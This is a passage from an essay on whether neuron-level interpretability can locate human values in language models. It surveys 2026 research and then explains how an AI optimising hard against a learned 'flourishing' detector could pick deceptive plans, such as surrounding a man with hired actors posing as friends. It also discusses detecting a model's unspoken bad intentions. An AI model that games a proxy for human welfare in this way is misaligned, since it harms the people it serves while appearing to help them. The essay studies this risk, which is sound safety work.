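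*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this was mostly a misreading. The last layer of that early image network had seemed almost impossible to interpret. In versions with the same size and training data but ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share.

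There is similar evidence for language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

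Reading a whole network is still a huge task. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off all but the strongest 7.8 per cent of certain neurons for each word or part of a word raised one open model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

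Critics also question how much understanding this work provides. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata himself calls it a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* also reports that Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' own models.

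These results are encouraging for finding simple concepts, but finding a person's values is still some way off. One of Shone and Dunlap's neurons adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is easy to interpret, but it corresponds to a word rather than to one thing in the world. A neuron that added the word "good" might likewise be active for good weather, good grammar and good lives.

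Values are also likely to involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If a model stores what Maria's father wants similarly, designers might be able to read the related concepts, such as cold, father and discomfort, but find no single place to edit. The emotion vectors in Claude came closer to representing welfare, but they mostly tracked the current passage rather than one person's lasting state.

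The closest practical test concerns harm and appears in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activated them and what they contributed. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. So a model's own parts can be a better guide to a concept than the words for it. In the same research, most of the methods tested for removing dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead, so an edit that appeared to make an AI care about flourishing could be similarly superficial.

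Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words. Recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more useful to look inside them but harder to check what is found there against what they write.

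### Searching for the highest score

Even a concept that passes every test can fail once an AI searches for whatever activates the concept most, because a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). A 2021 follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, argues that an approximate value function is therefore almost never good enough. A perfect model of human judgement wouldn't solve the problem either, because the AI would look for options that seem good to people, and these aren't always good.

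Whether this is disastrous depends on the kind of error. If a plan's score is its true value plus a random error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, about half of the highest-scoring plan's lead over the average will come from true value and half from luck. The plan's true value will be lower than its score, but searching through more plans will still tend to find better ones.

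Rare, large errors are much worse. Suppose one plan in 10,000 strongly activates the "human flourishing" neurons for the wrong reason, perhaps by surrounding Maria's father with actors who pretend to be his friends. An AI that compares ten plans has about a one in a thousand chance of finding such a plan, but an AI that compares 100,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it because it has the highest score. A neuron that mixes two concepts in 1 per cent of cases may be clear enough for a researcher to interpret, but a powerful search would end up choosing plans from that 1 per cent.

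More examples can correct some of these errors. People agree that hired actors aren't friends, so designers can include such cases in training and check that the neurons stay inactive. But people don't agree on whether Maria's father would flourish if a drug made him permanently content, or if he lived for 500 years with most of his memories replaced. The phrase "human flourishing" developed in a world without these options, and may have no settled meaning in these cases for more examples to reveal. Aeroplanes similarly made it unclear whether a landowner had a right to the air above a field.

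A value concept that designers find without using words is no safer than one they find with them. Cannell's examples of attraction to images suggest that artificial things can activate an innate drive without meeting the need it evolved for. An AI that searched widely enough would likewise find something that activates any given detector without being what the detector is meant to pick out.

Designers could locate two concepts of value separately and reject any plan on which the two concepts disagree. If each is wrong about one plan in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one plan in 100 million. But concepts that come from the same network and the same data will often be wrong about the same plans. If the second concept is wrong about a tenth of the plans that the first gets wrong, both will be wrong about one plan in 100,000, and an AI that compares 100,000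 plans will have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one such plan.

A phrase is therefore a fairly good way to find a concept and test it on cases people can judge, but a poor thing to maximise without limit. The assistant could compare fewer plans, stay close to situations like those it learned from, and ask Maria's father when its candidate concepts give different answers. Asking him works less well when he can't picture a plan's consequences, and a more capable assistant will come up with more such plans.
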